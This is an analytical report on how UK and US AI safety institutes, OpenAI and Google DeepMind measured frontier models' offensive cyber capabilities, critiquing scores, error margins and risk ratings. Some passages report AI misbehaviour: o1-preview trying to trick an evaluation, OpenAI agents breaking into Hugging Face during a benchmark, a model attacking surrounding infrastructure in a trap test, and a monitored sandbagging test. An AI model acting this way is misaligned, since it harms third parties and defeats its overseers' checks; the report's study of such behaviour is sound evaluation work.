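UK AISI's 47 capture-the-flag tasks covered six of the nine areas of cyber skill it considered relevant, including finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and working across networks. They left out social engineering, malicious code and knowledge of critical infrastructure. UK AISI rated each task separately for every area it touched, on the scale from technical non-expert to nation state, so a single task could be rated at apprentice level for exploitation and non-expert level for network operations. The people who wrote or adapted a task proposed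 its ratings, and one of the institute's cybersecurity researchers then adjusted them for consistency. The institute did not guarantee that the tasks resemble the real work of an apprentice or a practitioner.

UK AISI deliberately kept its prompts sparse. When human competitors had received fuller instructions for a task, it shortened those instructions to match its own style, which made the task harder for the models than it had been for people.

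The new Claude model solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 82% for its predecessor and 52% for GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks, the new model scored 36%, its predecessor 29% and GPT-4o 0%.

At apprentice level, the newer model solved five of 14 tasks (36%) and the older one solved four (29%). By the formula for independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 18 points, more than twice the seven-point gap. This comparison was one of the two cyber results in the public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The summary warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error, but it didn't give the number of apprentice-level tasks, so readers could not tell that the warning applied here.

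The two Claude models differed most in exploiting vulnerabilities at non-expert level, where the newer one solved 14 of 17 tasks (82%) and the older one solved 10 (59%). The institute described this as an improvement, but even this gap is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The models performed about equally at finding vulnerabilities at that level.

A score of 90% at the non-expert level left only about three of its 29 tasks unsolved, so a better model could hardly have shown a clear lead there. The harder levels kept the whole set useful, because nearly two-thirds of the apprentice tasks remained unsolved and UK AISI listed three tasks at practitioner level or above that no model solved. But most tasks tested the two lowest levels, and none required the skills of a nation state.

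#### What human help could and could not fix

UK AISI's staff also tried to find out how little help the model would need to complete three tasks it had failed. In one method, they added hints about the solution to the prompt. In the other, they watched the model work and could approve, edit or redirect each step.

The model failed even with help. In one task, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, the core of the task, even with further hints. In a web task, it sometimes named the right weakness but failed to write a working exploit, even after staff gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code. In a network task, it found all the devices and, once it understood what to do, drew up a correct plan but could not carry it out.

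These experiments were small and informal, and used tasks chosen because the model had failed them, but they are the most direct evidence in the joint report of why knowledge questions can mislead. In the web task, the model had the relevant fact, partly from its own suggestion and partly from the staff, so it would have answered a question about that fact correctly.

#### Cybench and the question of which agent to use

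On Cybench, the public set of 40 challenges, US AISI found that the new Claude model solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best reference model. Again the difference was one task, 13 against 14, which US AISI called smaller than measurement error. Averaged over single attempts, the new Claude model was ahead, with 26.5% against 25.8% for the next best model, but this difference is also too small to mean much.

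In late 2024, no model solved any of the 16 Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, so the benchmark could still measure improvement. When Cybench launched, unguided agents had solved no task that took the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The later results were better partly because US AISI allowed ten attempts per task.

The institutes had deliberately tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, to get a cautious estimate of whether a new model is more dangerous than those already available. o1-preview and GPT-4o may therefore have done worse than they could have, and the institutes warned that such tuning can produce arbitrary differences between models, especially where the gaps are small. Despite this advantage, the new Claude model only matched its rivals on Cybench, which is fairly good evidence that it was not a great step forward on this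 kind of task.

UK AISI also compared scores on its 15 public and 32 private tasks and found slightly lower performance on the private ones, which could mean that models had seen some public solutions in training. The institute considered the comparison highly uncertain because there were few tasks, the two sets differed in content, and the people who rated difficulty knew which tasks were public. It still took the results as some evidence that leaked solutions did not account for its qualitative conclusions.

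### The joint test of o1

The second joint report, in December 2024, covered o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model. The institutes used largely the same method, but the early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that a version better optimised for tools might perform better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

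The table shows the results of both reports side by side. All scores are Pass@10, and the task counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November | Best other model, November | o1, December | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK non-expert tasks | 90% (26 of 29) | 82% (about 24) | 79% (about 23) | 90% (about 26) |
| UK apprentice tasks | 36% (5 of 14) | 29% (4 of 14) | 46% or 36% | 46% (6 of 13) |
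| Cybench | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40) | 45% (18 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40) |

The o1 report gives two different scores for o1 on apprentice tasks. The summary has o1 at 46%, equal to Claude, while the results section has o1 at 36% and Claude at 46%. The results section counts 13 apprentice tasks, so 36% is not a possible score, since four solved tasks would be 31% and five would be 38%. Six would be 46%, so the summary is more likely to be right, unless the count of 13 is also a mistake. Either way, the two models were no more than a task or two apart.

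The two institutes ranked o1 and Claude in opposite orders. On the US institute's Cybench tests, o1 solved four more tasks than Claude, but it solved about three fewer on UK AISI's non-expert tasks. UK AISI considered the differences in its own results to be within the margin of error. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the content of the tests, since the three Cybench tasks that only o1 solved were all about cryptography. The fixes for o1's tool problems may also have worked better in one setup than in the other.

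o1 solved every Cybench task that any other model had solved, plus three that none of them had. Compared with the best single reference model, it was ahead on four tasks and behind on none. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that the same model would win all four tasks on which they differed. The result suggests that o1 was better, but more tasks would be needed to rely on it. o1 solved one of the three tasks that no other model had solved in only one of ten attempts, so it could easily have missed that task.

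The December report also incidentally shows how repeatable the scores were. US AISI ran the same Claude model on Cybench again, and its score rose from 32.5% to 35%. GPT-4o's average over single attempts rose from 19% to 21%, while o1-preview's stayed at 25.8%. Claude's increase amounts to one task, the same as the gap between Claude and the best reference model in November. US AISI may have changed its agents between the two runs.

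Differences of this size matter little over longer periods. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, a change far too large to be noise.

#### The limits that the institutes set out

Some of the disclaimers in the two reports are standard. The findings are preliminary, they cover a narrow range of abilities at one moment, and judging the size of a risk requires facts about the world that no model test contains. Other disclaimers have a direct bearing on how to read the scores:

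- The comparisons between models are only an aid to scientific interpretation. Both reports say that they "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".
- The error bars in the o1 report leave out the effect of agent design, so the true uncertainty is larger than the bars suggest.
- The institutes spent much less on each attempt than a human expert would cost, so a determined user with a larger budget might get further.
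- UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

With more than the 100 messages allowed, o1 might also have solved a few more tasks. The other models' success rates levelled off well before the limit, but US AISI found that o1 kept solving additional tasks beyond the point where the others stopped improving. Its Cybench score of 45% is therefore more likely than Claude's 35% to understate what the model could do.

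For the o1 test, US AISI added human judgement to the automatic scoring. Its cyber specialists, along with colleagues from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were and what the results might mean for real operations.

UK AISI also drew on a conversation-style test. In earlier work with o1-preview, it had found that the model could warn users when a technique might set off security alerts and advise them on avoiding this. It judged that o1 could probably do the same. Capture-the-flag tasks, which had become the institute's main cyber tests, would not measure this ability, though it might matter a good deal to an inexperienced attacker, so conversational testing was still useful.

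Both institutes wanted harder tests. UK AISI's set had only two tasks at expert level and none at either nation-state level. The institute called such tasks inherently difficult to build because real operations of that kind take so much skill and money. US AISI asked for more challenging and realistic evaluations as models improved, and listed gaps such as moving through a network after the first break-in and evading defenders. It also wanted better human baselines, since competition results are only a rough guide to how hard a task is for people. By 2026 US AISI's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was working with UK AISI on tests. In one of them, CAISI measured whether the model Kimi K3 could turn a given vulnerability into a complete exploit.

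### Question sets in the biology tests

The institutes' strongest support for the usual account is a remark about biology knowledge benchmarks. US AISI wrote that "marginal increases in performance on these benchmarks provide little relevant information". The o1 report repeats the passage word for word, but neither report contains a similar claim about cyber.

US AISI also kept using question sets. It ran five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice set on practical research tasks with scores from human experts for comparison. Claude without tools scored well below the experts on most of these parts. With a Python interpreter and software for handling DNA sequences, it slightly outperformed them on the questions about sequences. A question set can therefore include some hands-on work, so the two kinds of test are less distinct in practice than in their definitions.

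In December, US AISI rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions so that models had to produce the answer themselves. Scores for o1 and most of the other models fell, which suggests that the answer options had been helping them. However, the marking gave no credit for near misses, and many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

US AISI replaced a saturated type of biology test with harder questions, tools and open-ended answers. Its published cyber testing began with Cybench.

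## OpenAI's cyber findings from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's first published cyber tests, as in UK AISI's, experts conversed with the model and judged how useful it was. The company then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, and by 2026 it was asking models to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. Over the same period, the cyber risk level it assigned to its models rose from Low for GPT-4o to Critical, the highest level, for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also changed its tests and its rules for assigning levels, so the rise may not be due entirely to the models themselves.

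### GPT-4 in conversation with experts

In August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), some of the security specialists among them tried to use the model to find, assess and exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but it did badly at building exploits for them. Other specialists looked at social engineering, which means deceiving people to get into a system. GPT-4 drafted realistic phishing emails when it had background on the target, but it struggled with factual work such as listing possible targets.

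OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 could speed up parts of an attack, such as summarising collected data. It was no better than existing tools at reconnaissance, exploitation or finding a way through a network, and worse at complex work such as discovering new vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed these weaknesses to the model's short context window and its tendency to make things up.

The experts' findings are judgements, without scores or a comparison group, and they are based on early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI said the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. Still, the experts noticed the gap between knowledge and practical skill that later tests would measure. GPT-4 did well on MMLU's computer security questions, but the experts could not get it to produce good exploits.

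OpenAI's report also covers an early hands-on test, which the company treated as evidence about a different risk. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. It put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. Some of the tasks were effectively cyber tasks, including a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server. The model was ineffective at replicating itself. The centre could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, so OpenAI said further experiments were needed to reach a reliable conclusion.

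### The first framework and the 172 challenges

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated a model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model's overall level was its highest level in any category. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and recommended the levels.

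According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company could release a model only if its score with safeguards in place was Medium or lower, and could continue developing a model only if that score was High or lower.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains the first full set of cyber scores under this framework. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag tasks in web exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. The model worked in Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security tools, and could use tools for up to 30 rounds per attempt. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks, none of the collegiate-level ones and 1% of the professional-level ones.

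OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks at each level, but the percentages it reported give a rough limit. A score that rounds to 1% at another level requires at least 67 tasks there, so at most 105 of the 172 tasks were at high-school level. GPT-4o therefore solved at most about 21 tasks in total. These results strongly support the Low cyber level OpenAI assigned it.

GPT-4o often started with a reasonable strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but then failed because it stuck with a strategy that wasn't working, missed a key insight or carried out a plan poorly. It also sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window. A better scaffold could prevent this, so the scores somewhat understate what the model could have done.

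The difficulty labels also aren't comparable with those in other tests. UK AISI, which also allowed ten attempts, later found that GPT-4o solved 52% of its non-expert tasks. Either OpenAI's high-school tasks were harder than UK AISI's non-expert ones, or the UK setup suited the model better. At least by 2025, one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity experts decided what level of skill each challenge required, so another expert might have sorted the same tasks differently.

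In the 2024 GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that many of its medical question sets were "increasingly saturated" and that it would need more realistic evaluations. GPT-4o beat its predecessor on 21 of 22 text-based evaluations of clinical knowledge. It scored 89% on a set of US medical licensing questions, up from 78%, and 95% on MMLU's college biology questions. OpenAI's cyber tests had the opposite problem, since the model failed nearly all the harder tasks.

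The next models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI rated the cyber risk of o1-preview as Low in September 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, and gave o3-mini the same rating in early 2025. The Decoder also reports that o1-preview tried to trick the evaluation system during a test of its security skills. The government institutes' results for the full o1 in December 2024 were consistent with gradual progress.

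### A new framework and the end of the high-school challenges

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. It first applied Version 2 to o3 and o4-mini, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that neither model reached High in any of the three categories it now tracked: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cyber, High now applies to models that automate whole attacks or the hard parts of them.

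The new wording makes the ratings difficult to compare, because "does not reach High" includes models that would previously have been rated either Low or Medium.

OpenAI also had an outside security company, Irregular, test o3 and o4-mini. Irregular saw better performance than before, but found that the models could not reliably build on their own progress. In some cases they discovered a key piece of information needed for further access and then completely ignored it. As with Claude in UK AISI's web task, having the right information was not enough for them to succeed. They failed the hard challenges, and Irregular concluded that they did not pose a significant risk as tools for attack.

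In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI said it would no longer report results on high-school challenges, the easiest in its own suite, because they were "too easy to meaningfully provide signal". Roughly a year earlier, GPT-4o had failed about four-fifths of them. To keep trivial tasks out of the suite, OpenAI had required every collegiate and professional challenge, and most high-school ones, to involve chaining at least two exploitation steps and to need more than copying a textbook example.

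People who download the gpt-oss models can retrain them, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss by deliberately training it to be harmful. For cyber, they trained it in a coding environment to solve capture-the-flag challenges. The resulting model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on one set of challenges, and OpenAI judged both models to be below High.

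This tested a model's limits much harder than changing the prompt or the number of attempts would. The training material included high-school and collegiate challenges, some of them probably from OpenAI's own evaluation sets, so the score may, if anything, be too high. The result suggests that better elicitation (getting more out of a given model) would not have raised a model of that generation to High.

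### High as a precaution

Scores on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag suite rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach its High capability level, which the article paraphrases as being able to produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws or to assist stealthy intrusions into companies.

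The warning was about future models, so 76% was not enough for a High rating. OpenAI seems to have set no score on the suite that would trigger that rating. This fits the definition of High, because solving separate puzzles doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole operation against a defended target. Without such a threshold, outsiders could not predict the rating from the score.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution, without having established that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

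OpenAI had applied the High level to a specialised coding model in February. By July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

None of the three models reached Critical. In testing, the two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but OpenAI reported that they could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

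In August, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security work, to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to break out of the browser's protective sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI still placed that model at High. It raised the level for the next model, which did something similar autonomously, with nobody directing the research.

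### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to internal tests over the previous few days and to expert assessments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days later, says that the preliminary evidence about Astra had underscored the growing risks, as had a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

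On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

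OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports that OpenAI replaced nearly all of its cyber tests. OpenAI retired the internal capture-the-flag suite and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of publicly known software flaws, because models had saturated them. It had used these tests to assess whether models reached High. It adopted four public benchmarks, built two internal ones and added long tests against real software.

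#### What the new benchmarks measured

ExploitBench starts from 41 known flaws in V8. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the fix that the developers made, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, by checking for 16 separate capabilities. If $k_i$ is the number of them that the model shows on flaw $i$ over five attempts, the credit for that flaw is

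$$c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any attempt can run arbitrary code} \\ k_i/16 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the score is the average of $c_i$ over all 41 flaws.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected that the score partly reflected memory, since the flaws were old enough to have been in the training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, but it recalled a different one from a later year and succeeded with that. This still took a good deal of work, but the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit the flaw it is shown.

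OpenAI therefore made a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. The second version gives better evidence than the first because the model could not have memorised the answers.

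ExploitGym is larger and stricter than ExploitBench. It has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It gives no credit for partial progress, and another model checks that the attack used the intended flaw, so the detour that worked on ExploitBench would count as a failure. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

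OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face. Knowledge benchmarks pose no comparable risk to outsiders. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that keeps the environment offline throughout. It also turned the hardest tasks into a trap, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

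OpenAI's main finding from SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 known flaws in the JavaScript engines of two browsers, was that the public scoring program could not always determine whether a model had found the right flaw, which limited the score a model could achieve. OpenAI replaced the program with an agent that examines how each solution works, and shared the improvement with the benchmark's maintainer.

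The table gives the tests for which OpenAI reported scores for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two are Irregular's.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | analysing 262 compiled programs, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | attacking software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
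| CyScenarioBench | long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards. Astra solved all but about two of its 262 programs, so the benchmark will be of little use for measuring Astra's successors. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the score, because the programs come from 19 privately developed originals.

The gaps between Astra and Sol on Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber are too large to be chance, and the FrontierCyber gap is almost six standard errors. Astra also did better on CyScenarioBench, where its average success rate of 59% was 32 points higher than Sol's, but with only ten scenarios that difference is less than two standard errors.

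CyScenarioBench comes closest to the cyber ranges that UK AISI uses, because it tests long sequences of actions. Such scenarios matter for a level defined by complete attacks because a capture-the-flag score doesn't measure whether a model can keep a long operation going. On Irregular's set of smaller challenges, Astra succeeded every time at vulnerability research and simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection.

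#### The tests against real software

OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and asked it to compromise widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel. The agent could search the web and use up to 64 subagents. OpenAI's security experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results. They were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research, because in such work a human researcher normally recognises dead ends and points the model towards promising parts of a system.

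Astra built a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had provided lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which it did after another 12 hours. It also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

The results are impressive, but it is debatable whether they meet the definition. Its first condition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI named no products and described two successes in detail. Irregular also reported attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none succeeded against a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's and Irregular's findings are compatible if OpenAI's experts and Irregular defined "hardened"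 differently, or if the use of 64 subordinate agents and dozens of hours explains the difference.

Words like "many" leave OpenAI a lot of discretion, a complaint Jackson and colleagues make about risk thresholds generally. OpenAI used that discretion cautiously here, since it could have cited Irregular's results on fully hardened targets to argue for a lower rating.

#### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised successor, on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a tool for finding flaws and checking whether attackers could exploit them, with training meant to keep it within the limits users set. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI gave it a cybersecurity rating of Critical, compared with High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and initially offered it only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers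 used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of which were previously unknown.

These figures show what experts can do with the model, so they are not evidence of the autonomy described in the Critical definition. They are still relevant to risk because skilled attackers would also be working with the model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in a test without access to source code. It also completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, which uses business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, so that benchmark has little room left to measure improvement.

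### Whether a knowledge score ever set the level

OpenAI named the tests behind its cyber judgements at each stage, and none was a knowledge benchmark. Capture-the-flag tasks supported GPT-4o's Low rating. OpenAI tested for High with its internal capture-the-flag suite and CVE-Bench, and for Critical with exploit benchmarks, reverse engineering and supervised attacks on real software. Experts also gave their opinions, based on what the model did.

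The Astra card uses WMDP, the collection that includes WMDP-Cyber, to test whether a model could deliberately do badly on an exam without a monitor noticing. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It chose these questions because it needed a test on which the model would normally do well. OpenAI did not break the score down by subject, so the 84.8% does not show how well Astra did on the cyber questions.

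OpenAI treats biology differently, under the same framework and in the same document. Its High level for biological and chemical risk is informed by four tests that all ask questions about laboratory work. Two are multiple-choice, and on one of them, a private set of 60 questions, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold based on experts' answers. It passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI said that two of the four tests may have become saturated and that it was considering retiring them.

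The difference probably comes from how OpenAI defines High capability in each field. In biology, it depends on whether a model can meaningfully help a novice, and OpenAI thinks practical laboratory know-how is one of the main things novices lack. Questions about why an experiment failed are a reasonable test of whether a model can supply that know-how. In cyber, it depends on what a model can automate. A developer can test that directly in an isolated computer system, which is much easier than letting a model work with pathogens.

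### Why the level rose

| Model | Date | Main evidence | Cyber level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | experts' conversations; weak at building exploits | none, as the framework did not exist |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 172 challenges, ten attempts: 19% high school, 0% collegiate, 1% professional | Low |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | tests of security skills | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | failed Irregular's hard challenges | below High |
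| gpt-oss, trained for attacks | August 2025 | 3 points below o3 on a set of challenges | below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | a precaution, after an earlier model reached 76% on the internal suite | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | no autonomous complete attack on hardened targets | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | autonomous attacks on a browser and an operating system | Critical |

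OpenAI's cyber rating hardly changed between GPT-4o and gpt-oss, even though the models improved greatly. GPT-4o failed most high-school challenges, and OpenAI later dropped those challenges as too easy. OpenAI also replaced its four-level scale with a statement of whether a model reaches High, which would have hidden any improvement below that level.

The move to High in February 2026 followed a jump in scores on one internal suite, from 27% to 76% in three months. Better elicitation may account for some of the jump, since a newer scaffold or a larger budget can raise scores a lot. Wei and colleagues improved an unchanged model's results by more than 40%, but the suite scores nearly tripled, so most of the jump probably came from better models. The timing of the new rating also reflects a decision to act before the evidence was conclusive, and a stricter reading of the same definition could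 have delayed it.

When OpenAI moved from a High to a Critical rating, it changed both the tests and the model, which would normally make the cause hard to identify. But it also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new benchmarks, where Astra was clearly ahead, and it had already measured GPT-5.6 against the Critical level in July. The comparison is weaker for the long tests against real software, which contributed a great deal to the conclusion. OpenAI reports no result for Sol under the same conditions, with the same number of subagents and hours, so elicitation may explain part of the difference between the two models.

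The biggest change in the framework was the effect of a rating. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its score down to Medium. Under the current rules, the rating reflects what the model can do, and OpenAI decides separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. This allowed OpenAI to release Astra two days after rating it Critical, initially limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

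## Google DeepMind's hands-on tests from Gemini 1.0 onward

Google DeepMind gave its first Gemini models hands-on cyber tasks. By 2025, some of its capture-the-flag challenges had become too easy, and it moved on to harder ones. Because a test score doesn't show how much a model would help a real attacker, its researchers also proposed measuring how much the model would cut the cost of an attack.

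### Gemini 1.0 and the first challenge sets

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, summarises tests for five kinds of dangerous capability, including offensive cybersecurity. Google gave the models a command line and a range of capture-the-flag challenges. The summary gives no solve rates, but it reports that the strongest versions solved various entry-level challenges and that every model struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning.

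Google also tested whether the models could pick out security fixes among code changes and spot vulnerabilities in the source code of single functions. Accuracy on both tasks was "notably low". These tests measure a skill rather than the recall of facts, though they look more like a question set because the model only has to judge a piece of code.

The summary lists no cyber knowledge questions. Google did use question sets for other risks, including more than 360 questions on the hazards of chemicals and multiple-choice tests on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The same report describes saturation as a problem only in datasets that test for social bias, where accuracy was close to 99%. In cyber, the models failed the harder tasks, as GPT-4o later did on OpenAI's challenges.

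Google promised more detail in a separate paper, and in March 2024 Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Google was still using the paper's three challenge sets in 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later technical report, describes them as follows:

- InterCode-CTF, a public set of 76 challenges at the level of a college student
- 13 challenges that Google wrote itself, at the level of a graduate student
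- 13 challenges from Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking practice, at the level of an experienced professional

According to *Gemini 2.5*, a model that does poorly on these sets cannot fully automate an attack, but it might still speed up a human attacker, especially in parts of an attack that the challenges don't cover. Gemini 1.0's difficulties with longer challenges were therefore good evidence that it could not carry out an attack alone, but weak evidence about how much it could help a person.

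### Why Google's researchers turned to costs

A year later, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticised both kinds of test in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They raised the familiar doubts about multiple-choice tests, memorisation and a poor match with real offensive work, but did not mention saturation.

Their objections to capture-the-flag challenges were at least as serious. A typical challenge has artificial constraints and a single target, while a real attacker may face a complex company network, so the scores may misrepresent what a model can do. Even if accurate, a high score on a reverse-engineering challenge may not help a company's security team decide whether to buy new protection or change how it responds to incidents.

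The researchers argued that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make attacks much cheaper. Finding an unknown vulnerability, for example, can take experts months, so only well-funded groups have been able to carry out some attacks. If a model did part of that work, more people could afford them. The researchers compared their approach to how economists measure inflation: they chose a "basket" of typical attacks and tracked how each new model changes its cost.

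### From real cases to test challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues started by looking at how attackers already use AI. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts from over 20 countries that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. These included attempts by known hacking groups, which had asked Gemini about topics such as published vulnerabilities, more persuasive fraudulent emails and ways to sort through stolen documents.

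They sorted examples of this misuse by the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They then used the misuse data and records of other attacks to choose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, attacking databases through websites, planting malicious scripts in web pages, and exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities.

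The misuse data record what attackers tried to do with AI, but not whether it worked. The data also would not include attackers who avoided identification.

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the stages of an attack where cost holds attackers back. They drew up a list of likely bottlenecks from reports on real break-ins by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. To check the list, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds.

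Each expert took two attacks and estimated, stage by stage, how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need without AI. Seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. The experts then commented on each other's figures and could revise their own. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

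| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | prepares the means of attack | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | uses a weakness to break in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
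| Actions on objectives | steals data or does damage | 5 | 17.6% |

The paper's percentages are probably averages over all 13 attacks, because they add up to about 100%. The paper says its averages cover only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck, but that can't be true of the percentages, because four of them are below the 10% needed to qualify as one.

The SolarWinds attack alone raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

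Finally, the researchers selected 50 challenges that test skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Because the library is private, models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in one system, some to avoid detection, and some to reach a goal in a simulated network.

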